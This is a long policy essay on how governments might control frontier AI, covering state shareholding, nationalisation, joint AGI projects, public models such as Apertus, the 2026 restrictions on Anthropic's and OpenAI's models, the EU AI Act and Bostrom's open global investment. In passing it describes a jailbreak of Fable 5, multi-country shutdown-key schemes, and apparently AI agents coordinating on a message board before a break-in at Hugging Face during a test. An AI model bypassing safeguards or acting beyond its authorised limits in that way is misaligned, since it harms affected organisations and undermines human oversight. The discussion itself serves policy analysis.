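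An independent board also doesn't remove the regulator's conflict of interest, because the money still goes to the public and elected officials still want it to grow. And the more insulated the fund's managers are from politicians, the less voters can influence how they vote the fund's shares.

Non-voting shares stop officials from using the stake to interfere in a company, so they are a good answer to people who fear that politicians will censor chatbots. They don't reduce the conflict of interest that concerns Nathan Sanders and Schneier, since the government would still lose money when it passed a strict rule.

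A broad portfolio deals with the conflict best. If a safety law cut the value of AI companies by 10%, a $1 trillion fund invested only in those companies would lose $100 billion. A fund of the same size with a fifth of its money in AI would lose $20 billion, and might recover some of that if the law helped other businesses it owned. But spreading the money out leaves a fund with a small share of the votes in each company. Norway's fund, with more than $2 trillion, owns about 1.5% of the average company it invests in.

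A government could copy Norway's ban on its fund buying shares at home. This would remove most of the conflict between the government's roles as shareholder and regulator, because the fund would own only foreign companies, which are regulated mainly by other governments. The ban would suit Denmark or Kenya well, but it would stop a United States fund from buying shares in nearly all the important AI companies.

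| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board | The fund from political favours | Voters can't direct its votes |
| Non-voting shares | Companies from political orders | All votes |
| Votes tied to the directors, as at Intel | Managers from political orders | Nearly all votes, and it strengthens the managers |
| Broad portfolio | The fund from one company's failure, and regulators from much of the conflict | Too few votes in each company to matter |
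| No shares in domestic companies | Regulators from most of the conflict | Any stake in the companies the government has most power to regulate |

All five make the public's money safer or the government less likely to abuse its stake, but they also give the public less say. A golden share, by contrast, gives the government a veto but pays no dividends, so the government loses no dividends if it vetoes a dangerous model. However, the veto is easy to abuse.

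A government could therefore separate its financial rights from its control rights. A broad fund could collect the money through non-voting shares, which would give its managers no power to stop a model. A safety agency, whose staff would have no stake in the companies' profits, could hold a golden share with a short list of vetoes. To limit abuse, the law could make the agency publish its reasons each time it used or threatened to use a veto, and let the company appeal to a court. The government got what it wanted at Granite City without a formal veto, which is why the rule would have to cover threats. The separation would be weak if one president could dismiss the heads of both bodies.

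## State-run development and publicly built AI

A government that builds an AI model itself can control it without shares or a veto. A government could take over the existing developers, run one national project with their help, or build AGI jointly with other countries. A more modest option is to build public models alongside private companies' models, as Switzerland has done.

Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. OpenAI had just signed a contract with the Pentagon, which Altman admitted was "definitely rushed". He said he wanted to calm a dispute between the military and Anthropic that had raised the prospect of the government nationalising an AI laboratory (Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026)).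 His remark is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, which opposes concentrating power among "a few companies, governments, or individuals".

The table shows how the three kinds of state-run development would probably work.

| | Full nationalisation | One national project | Joint project of several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials and the managers they appoint | The government, through contracts | Member countries, by vote |
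| Who owns the models | The state | The state, if the contracts say so | An international organisation |
| Legal basis | A new law, with compensation | Contracts, plus a law to stop rival projects | A treaty and laws in each country |
| Staff | Join the public payroll or leave | Mostly stay with the contractors | Mostly stay with the contractors |
| Computing power | The state takes over chips and leases | The project pools it | Members divide it among their territories |

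### Taking over a company

No current law clearly lets an American president take over an AI company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 once let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills to prevent a strike, even during the Korean War.

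The rest of the Act mainly gives the government access to what companies make. The government can put its own orders first and make a company accept a contract. In February 2026, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which wouldn't allow its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have made. The government could demand the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, and the Act's broad wording arguably supports that. Or it could order Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself stopped refusing. That looks like a demand for a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly authorise, and it might violate the company's freedom of speech.

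No court had to decide, because by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned it across the government, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Congress may narrow the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters.

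Congress could nationalise AI companies by law, but it would have to pay their owners. Buying OpenAI at its March valuation and Anthropic at its offering price would cost about $2.35 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government collects in a year. Google DeepMind would be harder to take over because Google has built its AI into the rest of its business. *Soft Nationalization* raises this difficulty about both Google and Meta.

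Nationalizing AI companies would cost much less if they failed first. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, suggest waiting for that. They argue that new models lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source rivals give away models nearly as good. Under their plan, the government would turn the failed companies' research operations into national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres, much as they run water and electricity.

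Investors haven't rejected the companies so far, and they bought about $94 billion of Anthropic's shares three months after the essay appeared. A government that took over a bankrupt laboratory would also take on expensive obligations. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over eight years, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. The government would have to honour those contracts, renegotiate them or let the suppliers take the loss. Altman opposed a rescue, saying, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail."

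### Whether the staff would stay

Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers like civil servants and let anyone who objected go elsewhere. This could seriously set back public AI development if the people who left were the ones who knew how to build the next model.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical worker at a leading laboratory, describes a hypothetical nationalisation. The government forces a company to hand over a model, but the model is out of date within a year. Officials then demand the latest model, and later a version without its refusals, which the company delivers late. A few senior safety researchers resign, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors become nervous, so the company can't raise the money to pay for chips it has already ordered. The government rescues the company but adds security clearances and paperwork, which drive out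 more staff, and the state ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

This is a thought experiment, and its best evidence is indirect. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't rejoined the leaders by early 2026, jhallard notes. That shows a good team is hard to buy, but it doesn't show that government pressure would destroy one. The thought experiment also assumes that researchers could join another leading laboratory. If the government took over every leading laboratory, researchers who quit would have to move abroad or leave the field. As AI does more of the research, a state that holds the best models may also need fewer of the people who built them.

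China's government has far more power over its companies than the US government does, but it also has reasons to avoid taking over AI laboratories. A seized laboratory might lose its best engineers and slow down. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes China's approach as "state steering", in which officials influence companies through procurement, data rules and access to computing power. The article predicts that the United States will also leave its laboratories in private hands, but treat them increasingly like defence contractors, unless a crisis leads it to go further.

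### One national project

In a national project, the government would pay and set the goals while companies did most of the work. The US Atomic Energy Commission worked this way after the Second World War, when it owned the nuclear plants and laboratories, and companies and universities operated them. In 2024, the technology publication OODA Loop reported that one AI researcher had suggested copying this arrangement, but the publication argued that government ownership would stifle experimentation.

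The government could hire willing companies under ordinary contracts. It would need a new law to stop everyone else from building similar models, and it might need an exemption from competition law.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of merging Western countries' AGI efforts into one. A merged project could be more careful because it would have no Western rival to beat. Forethought thinks this benefit may be modest, because regulation could also slow a race between companies. Competition can also help safety, since companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

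The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies working separately would reach AGI in 30 months and China in 36. If pooling all their chips saved the Americans 6 months, their lead would grow from 6 months to 12, and they could spend the extra time on safety. But China might respond by pooling its own chips. If it also saved 6 months, the lead would be back to 6 months, and both countries would have less time to prepare. If bureaucracy then delayed the American project by 3 months, the lead would shrink to 3 months.

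Security is uncertain for a similar reason. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government expertise, but it would also be a more tempting target, because a state that wanted to steal the model's weights could concentrate its spies on that one project.

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. With several laboratories, a rival can expose misconduct or sell the public a comparable model. A single project could promise to do business openly, but it wouldn't lose customers to a competitor if it broke the promise. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain.

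The case for a single AI project depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from this cause below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept the rest of Forethought's analysis and still prefer a single project, if it would move more slowly.

Some supporters say that one project is inevitable because training is becoming so expensive. Forethought replies that high costs reduce the number of projects but don't necessarily reduce it to one. Let R be the industry's total revenue and C the cost of staying at the frontier. If n projects share the revenue equally, each covers its costs as long as

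R / n ≥ C, which means n ≤ R / C

If total revenue were $300 billion and each project cost $100 billion, three projects could survive. They would have to merge into one for economic reasons only if total revenue fell below twice the cost of a single project.

A compromise would limit the central project to pre-training models (the first and usually most expensive stage of training) and testing them for safety. Private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. This would keep the market open, but the central project would still have the most powerful models first.

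### A project of several countries

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, a consortium of countries that began building a worldwide satellite network in 1964. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The organisation would own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them.

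The United States would get 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, but companies would have no votes. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

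The rule that six of the nine founders must agree to a release matters more than it seems to. Before anyone had bought the last 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points already allocated. If only those 77 points counted, it would have 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. Under the rule, any four founders could still block a release. But the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves the rule out, so the United States might start with complete control.

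The proposal also includes physical limits on American power. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The members would encrypt the model's weights and divide them, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing. In a version that requires three members to recover a key, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each member knows one point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two members can't work out the key. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, however, so a government with soldiers at the data centre might still copy it then.

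The other founders have some bargaining power because American companies depend on them for parts of the chip supply chain. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if the United States went ahead alone. Members would also agree not to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any model without permission. Countries that followed the rules would receive some of the profits even if they never joined, which would give them a reason not to race or steal the models. Countries that broke the rules would be cut off from all AI-related trade.

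One proposed international project to build advanced AI would give people in many countries a claim on the benefits, though most of humanity would have little say. The proposal comes from a series that Forethought published in January 2026 and describes as work in progress. Its author tentatively favors an international project but has become less confident, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

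### The Manhattan Project and CERN

Supporters of a national project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. That project showed that a government can organise research on a huge scale very quickly. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Contractors did much of the work, including the chemical company DuPont, which built the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

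But the government was the bomb's only customer, and no private industry existed for it to take over. *Soft Nationalization* points out that leading AI companies have more than a trillion dollars of private funding, customers throughout the economy and tens of thousands of workers. Moving all this into a secret government programme would disrupt businesses that have nothing to do with defence. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects that the comparison also helps those companies, because it makes any limit on them look unpatriotic.

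The Manhattan Project is a poor example of public control. Most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the full story only after he became president. Britain contributed scientists, but a 1946 American law cut it off from most of the results. A partner country in an AGI project would therefore have good reason to want its own data centres and a way to shut the system down.

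CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more attractive model of cooperation. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each has one vote, and richer countries pay more. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

The CERN model works partly because the Higgs boson had no commercial value, so no company was racing to find it, and publishing the discovery didn't help anyone build a weapon. An AGI laboratory would have commercial rivals and military value, and it couldn't safely publish everything it made. CERN's budget is also only about $1.5 billion a year, while OpenAI's planned commitments average $175 billion a year. CERN is therefore a better model for shared safety research than for a race to AGI. A Forethought podcast on the joint project presents Intelsat as an alternative model, which would treat AGI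 as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project.

### The AI Public Option

Before they considered nationalisation, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier proposed a government programme to build AI models that anyone could use, in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023). In 2026, they wrote that the aim is to set "a competitive baseline" that private companies must match to win business. The government could decide what data went into a model and how it behaved, while leaving chip production and data centres to private companies.

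They considered two simpler policies in 2023. The government could license a private model, but then the public wouldn't control how the company trained it. It could also rely on nonprofits, but a nonprofit can change its purpose without asking the public, as they thought OpenAI had done. They accepted that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but thought wider access would still make it worthwhile.

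Other supporters want governments to own more of what AI depends on. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper that Lockwood summarises in notes, includes publicly owned cloud computing and data in public AI, as well as models.

### Apertus and its relatives

The best example of a public model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in more than a thousand languages. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data.

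A standard rule estimates the operations needed for training as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and four more to learn from it. For the larger Apertus model this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. That is below the 10²⁵ threshold in Bernie Sanders's bill and about 160 times below the limit in Forethought's treaty.

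The training took roughly 6 million hours of chip time. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour would cost about $15 million. The figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and Switzerland already had the supercomputer.

On general language tests, the larger model did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier, but the larger model was weaker at mathematics and programming. Sanders and Schneier concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they value its openness, use of renewable power and respect for copyright.

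Spain's national supercomputing centre has trained a 40-billion-parameter model designed to work well in Spanish and the country's other official languages. Singapore set aside S$70 million, about US$52 million, for models that can handle Southeast Asian languages. Its researchers now build largely on models that Google, Meta and Alibaba have released. This saves money but leaves the public project dependent on what private companies choose to release.

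### What public money could buy

The public budgets are tiny beside those of the leading companies.

| Project or company | Amount |
|---|---|
| Apertus, estimated chip time | $15 million |
| Singapore's language-model programme | $52 million |
| American research computing, proposed by a federal task force in 2023 | $2.6 billion |
| OpenAI's planned infrastructure commitments, yearly average | $175 billion |
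| Alphabet's capital spending for 2026, as forecast in February | $175–185 billion |

Private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar the United States gives to NAIRR, its shared computing resource for researchers, according to an estimate cited by Lawfare.

These comparisons exaggerate the cost of catching up, because companies spend much of the money on serving customers. At Apertus's cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $2.4 billion. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research budget at $200 billion a year, so the United States could afford such a run. But the model would soon be out of date. Two runs a year, plus an equal amount for experiments, would cost nearly $10 billion before salaries. A large country could afford that, but Switzerland probably couldn't.

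### Whether a public model changes who controls the frontier

A model like Apertus has almost no direct effect on AI companies' most dangerous decisions. OpenAI can test a hacking agent or release a new model regardless of what researchers in Zurich do. Apertus also puts little commercial pressure on these companies. Schneier and Sanders say that free models are only a few months behind the leading ones, so the companies already face competition from better models than Apertus.

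Even a public model that isn't the best in the world can change what a government is able to do. A ministry with a model good enough to translate documents or answer tax questions doesn't have to accept a company's terms for those jobs. The people who build the model also learn how training works, and some of them could later inspect private laboratories. Officials who have trained a large model are harder to mislead about what a safety test would cost.

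A public laboratory at the frontier would have more influence over private companies, since customers and researchers could move to it. But it would also be another competitor. If its budget depended on keeping up with OpenAI, its managers would have the same reason as Larch's owners to skip three months of safety tests.

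## Private companies under public rules or worldwide shareholding

A government can stop a dangerous model by forbidding its release, without owning an AI company or running a laboratory. In June 2026 the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models and then persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. In August the European Commission gained the legal power to restrict models in Europe. Nick Bostrom would combine such rules with worldwide shareholding, so that people and states everywhere could own part of the company that builds AGI.

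### The order that shut down Fable 5

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in which he praised his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. He told agencies to work out how to measure the hacking skills of AI models. Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners got them. A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

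Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter didn't explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of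 hours on Fable without finding a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, saying it had responded recklessly to concerns about vulnerabilities and damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders had little chance of judging between the two accounts because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

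Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) infers that the directive's legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent chip companies such notices about particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

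Export controls are a poor way to make a model safe, because they depend on who receives a technology. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital lost access. Companies may now build such checks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers to consider whether they need them.

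The government relented after 18 days. In the last week of June it let a small group of American organisations use Mythos. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, among other things. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He might have meant that a security flaw had been fixed, but a government could also use the word to mean that a chatbot praises the president.

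### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for a limited preview and the company had told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

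The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The administration approved a general release, which began on July 9. Altman said the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and Lutnick took part in the approval, as Quartz (2026) reported.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
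|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | A request, with no known legal order |
| Start | June 12, after release | June 26, before general release |
| Who lost access | Everyone, though the order named only foreigners | Everyone except about 20 partners |
| End | June 30, when the government withdrew the order | July 9, after government tests and approval |

OpenAI complied, but said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computers against hackers. The Fable order had just shown what could happen to a company that lost the government's trust, so a request from the same officials was hard to refuse. OpenAI was also still discussing a government stake in the company.

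These cases show that a government can stop a model within hours without owning any shares in the company. But neither company had a published standard to meet. Binding standards for releasing such models still didn't exist when GPT-5.6 came out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay...* The restrictions also applied only to customers' access, so they would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face later that July, which happened during a test.

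Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The request is reasonable, though a company that has just lost its best product for reasons it disputes would naturally make it.

### Europe's power to stop a model

The European Union has come closest to such a process. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their makers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

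The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has unusually powerful capabilities, and so poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It doesn't need permission to release the model. If the Commission lacks the information to judge whether the company is complying, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and run its own evaluation. It can then ask the company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company if it refuses. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

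The power over market access matters more than the fines. In the earlier example, Larch's owners gained $1 billion on average by skipping three months of safety tests. If Larch has revenue of $20 billion a year, the largest fine is $600 million, so skipping the tests would still be profitable even if the fine were certain. But if a quarter of Larch's revenue comes from Europe, losing that market would cost it $5 billion a year.

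If Europe banned a model, the company could still sell it elsewhere, and a hacker in Brazil could use it against a hospital in Belgium. The Act also excludes military uses, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents during research. But the company would know the rules beforehand and could appeal to a court, which makes the process much better than the unpublished order against Anthropic, though probably slower.

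### Three American proposals

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None had become law by December 4, 2026, when Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

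Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for companies to meet beforehand. This lets officials respond to dangers nobody has foreseen. However, a company that thinks officials are punishing it for something else would have less to cite in its defense.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Suppose companies finish ten such models in a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine six. The other four would have to wait, whereas they would reach the public unexamined if the regulator only had the power to block releases. An approval rule is therefore safer when officials are overworked, but it also lets them hold back a harmless model by doing nothing.

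The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene most directly inside the companies, by placing government evaluators there. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents' message board before the attack. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and Hugging Face would be an obvious claimant. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of these measures would take 18 months to start, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months.

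| Measure | Who can stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Order against Anthropic | Commerce Department | National security, with the evidence unpublished |
| Request to OpenAI | The administration, if the company agrees | Concerns about coding, biology and hacking abilities |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, within the EU | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Danger, without binding federal safety standards |
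| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Danger, or no approval yet |
| SAFE AI Act draft | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Danger, or growth in capabilities beyond a set limit |

All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which shut down Fable. A law can make officials publish their reasons and answer to a court, but the president still chooses the Commerce Secretary. People who fear a politicised regulator would also need to protect its head, for example with a fixed term.

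### A company anyone can buy into

Rules alone leave the profits with whoever already owns the company. In Bostrom's model, "open global investment", one or more private companies would develop AGI under a host government's safety rules and sell shares to people and states around the world. Bostrom thinks the AI industry already roughly fits this model, and he aims partly to discourage changes that would move it further away, such as nationalisation.

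Bostrom's main example is an American company called AGI Corp. It sells shares on the stock market in a way that spreads ownership widely. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, may buy shares too, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country. Ideally, charities that exist to benefit all of humanity also own a significant part. The US government can block unsafe products and halt development until the company meets its standards. It might also help AGI Corp build a long lead, for instance by letting it buy competitors or by restricting their access to chips. In another version, several companies compete without this help. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two.

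AGI Corp might have Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with 10 and Class C shares with 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A. The other classes might be only for citizens of countries that accept an agreement on responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders. Bostrom offers these numbers merely as an illustration, but they would matter a great deal. Suppose the company issues a billion shares in these proportions:

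| Class | Shares | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 million | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 million | 1% | 84.7% |

A country that bought 200 million Class A shares would reach the 20% limit but have only 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes should be widely distributed, so he presumably wouldn't want such an uneven split. But a company could have this split and still call itself open to the world.

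### Whether it includes more people than a national project

Bostrom questions the common assumption that a government project would represent the public better than a company would. He argues that an American project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who aren't American, and that even Americans might lose control of it.

He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction f of the world's people share something equally and the rest get nothing, then

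Gini = 1 − f

Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project whose benefits they shared equally would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the Gini coefficient of worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is as unequal as 8% to 10% of people sharing everything equally. AGI Corp would therefore distribute benefits more equally than the national project, but still very unequally. He adds that many countries would tax their own citizens' dividends and spend the money on people who own no shares.

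The comparison is fragile because it assumes that a national project gives foreigners nothing. If Americans kept 95% of the proceeds and everyone else shared 5% equally, the Gini coefficient would fall to about 0.91, the same as for stock ownership. The national project would then have an advantage for the poor, since every Kenyan would get something, whereas AGI Corp would pay only Kenyans who had bought shares. But a government might never send that 5% abroad, and doing so wouldn't give foreigners any influence over the project.

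Bostrom's argument about feasibility is stronger. Investors would supply the money, the companies' leaders would have less reason to resist, and courts already know how to apply company law. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* estimates that his model would take months to set up, while a national or international project would take years, although many of the paper's ratings are its author's own judgement. Events have since supported Bostrom. Anthropic was private in 2025, and by the end of 2026 its shares were on the stock market without any new law or treaty.

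He concedes that foreign governments might prefer a joint project like Intelsat, the satellite consortium. An official partnership could seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and the United States would collect most of the tax on AGI Corp's profits.

### Votes follow wealth

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence over AGI Corp, but argues that the realistic alternatives, a private company or an American government project, would probably give them even less. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for people who can't afford them, and let those people decide how to vote.

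At Anthropic's offering price, 1% of the company costs about $15 billion, more than a tenth of what Kenya produces in a year. A finance minister who put that much into one company would be risking money needed for schools, though the shares might turn out to be a good investment. Rich countries' funds can buy shares much more easily, and some already have.

Fund managers would also do much of the voting. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, who also make decisions for millions of people. But citizens have equal votes and can remove a politician, while savers with more money have more influence, and a saver who dislikes how a fund votes can usually only move the money elsewhere.

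Wei Dai, a commenter on Bostrom's paper, objects that the model would legitimise enormous rewards for people who increased the risk of human extinction. Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to that risk. Bostrom replies that society should be reluctant to confiscate wealth from people who followed the existing rules, and that blame is a better response. He would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but not taxes close to 100%. That extra 10% would have little effect on the people Dai has in mind. Anthropic's seven founders together held about $140 billion in shares at the offering price, so none of them would owe it.

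### What the host government could still do

A foreign investor in AGI Corp has to trust the United States not to seize the company once it becomes extremely valuable. Bostrom suggests several protections. The government could promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise AGI Corp or impose special punitive taxes, which would rule out a bill like the one Bernie Sanders introduced. The company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Rich and powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

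Foreign countries could even have a way to switch off the data centres. M countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the computers would run only while at least N messages arrived. Stopping them would therefore take

M − N + 1 countries

With nine countries and N set at 4, it would take six of the countries to shut the system down. A president who seized the company might find that its computers didn't work. An American government worried about national security might never agree to this, especially if rival states held some of the keys.

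One commenter argued that Trump had made American guarantees worthless. Bostrom called that an overstatement, since foreign investors were still buying American assets and interest rates on long-term government bonds weren't especially high. He argued that if investors distrust Washington's other promises but still trust its property law, that is a reason to build on property law. Anthropic's share offering has since supported his view, as it succeeded only five months after the government shut off the company's best models.

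A bigger weakness is that a government can favour its own citizens without seizing anything. Bostrom says that the United States might restrict sales of AI to other countries, and the Fable order soon did so. Singapore's fund GIC, a large investor in Anthropic, kept its claim on the profits, but the order barred Singaporeans from the company's best models. Overseas data centres wouldn't have helped, because the government wanted to control who used the models and didn't need to take the company's property to do that.

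Stronger protection for investors can also conflict with safety. If foreign governments can resist an American seizure by moving computers and weights beyond American control, the company may be able to resist an American safety order in the same way. Bostrom wants the host government to keep its power to stop dangerous development, so the legal and technical protections would have to block a disguised seizure but allow a safety order. Officials justified the Fable order on national security grounds, which suggests that it would be hard to tell the two apart.

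Bostrom also thinks ordinary regulation will be too slow if AI improves very quickly, and he compares the task to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement. He suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or a permanent oversight board. These arrangements would help with speed, but they would also make the outcome depend more on a few people who know one another well, and the company and the government would be less likely to act as independent checks.

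### Owners who want profit

Another critic of the paper argues that AGI Corp's directors would put shareholders' returns ahead of humanity's interests, and that competition would push them to move quickly. The critic also fears that a temporary arrangement would become permanent, because the richest company in history could block any later reform. Bostrom replies that the government would regulate harmful but profitable activities, as it does in other industries. He adds that a public benefit corporation's directors could put its mission ahead of profit, and that AGI could change shareholders' lives so much that they would care about more than their dividends.

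That last reply works better for small shareholders than for large ones. Suppose releasing a model would earn $2 a share but add a 1% chance of a catastrophe that could kill everyone. A teacher with 100 shares would surely refuse to take that risk for $200, but someone with 100 million shares, and a million times as many votes, would gain $200 million and might be reckless enough to accept. Spreading shares widely would help only if the small shareholders together could outvote the large ones, which depends on the voting rights of each share class.

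Some critics think no shareholding plan is adequate because nobody should build AGI yet. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, argued that an international halt would deal directly with the danger of AI taking over, whereas Bostrom's model wouldn't. Bostrom agrees that his model isn't suitable for people who want to stop AGI completely. He compares ways to develop AGI and doesn't try to settle whether anyone should develop it.

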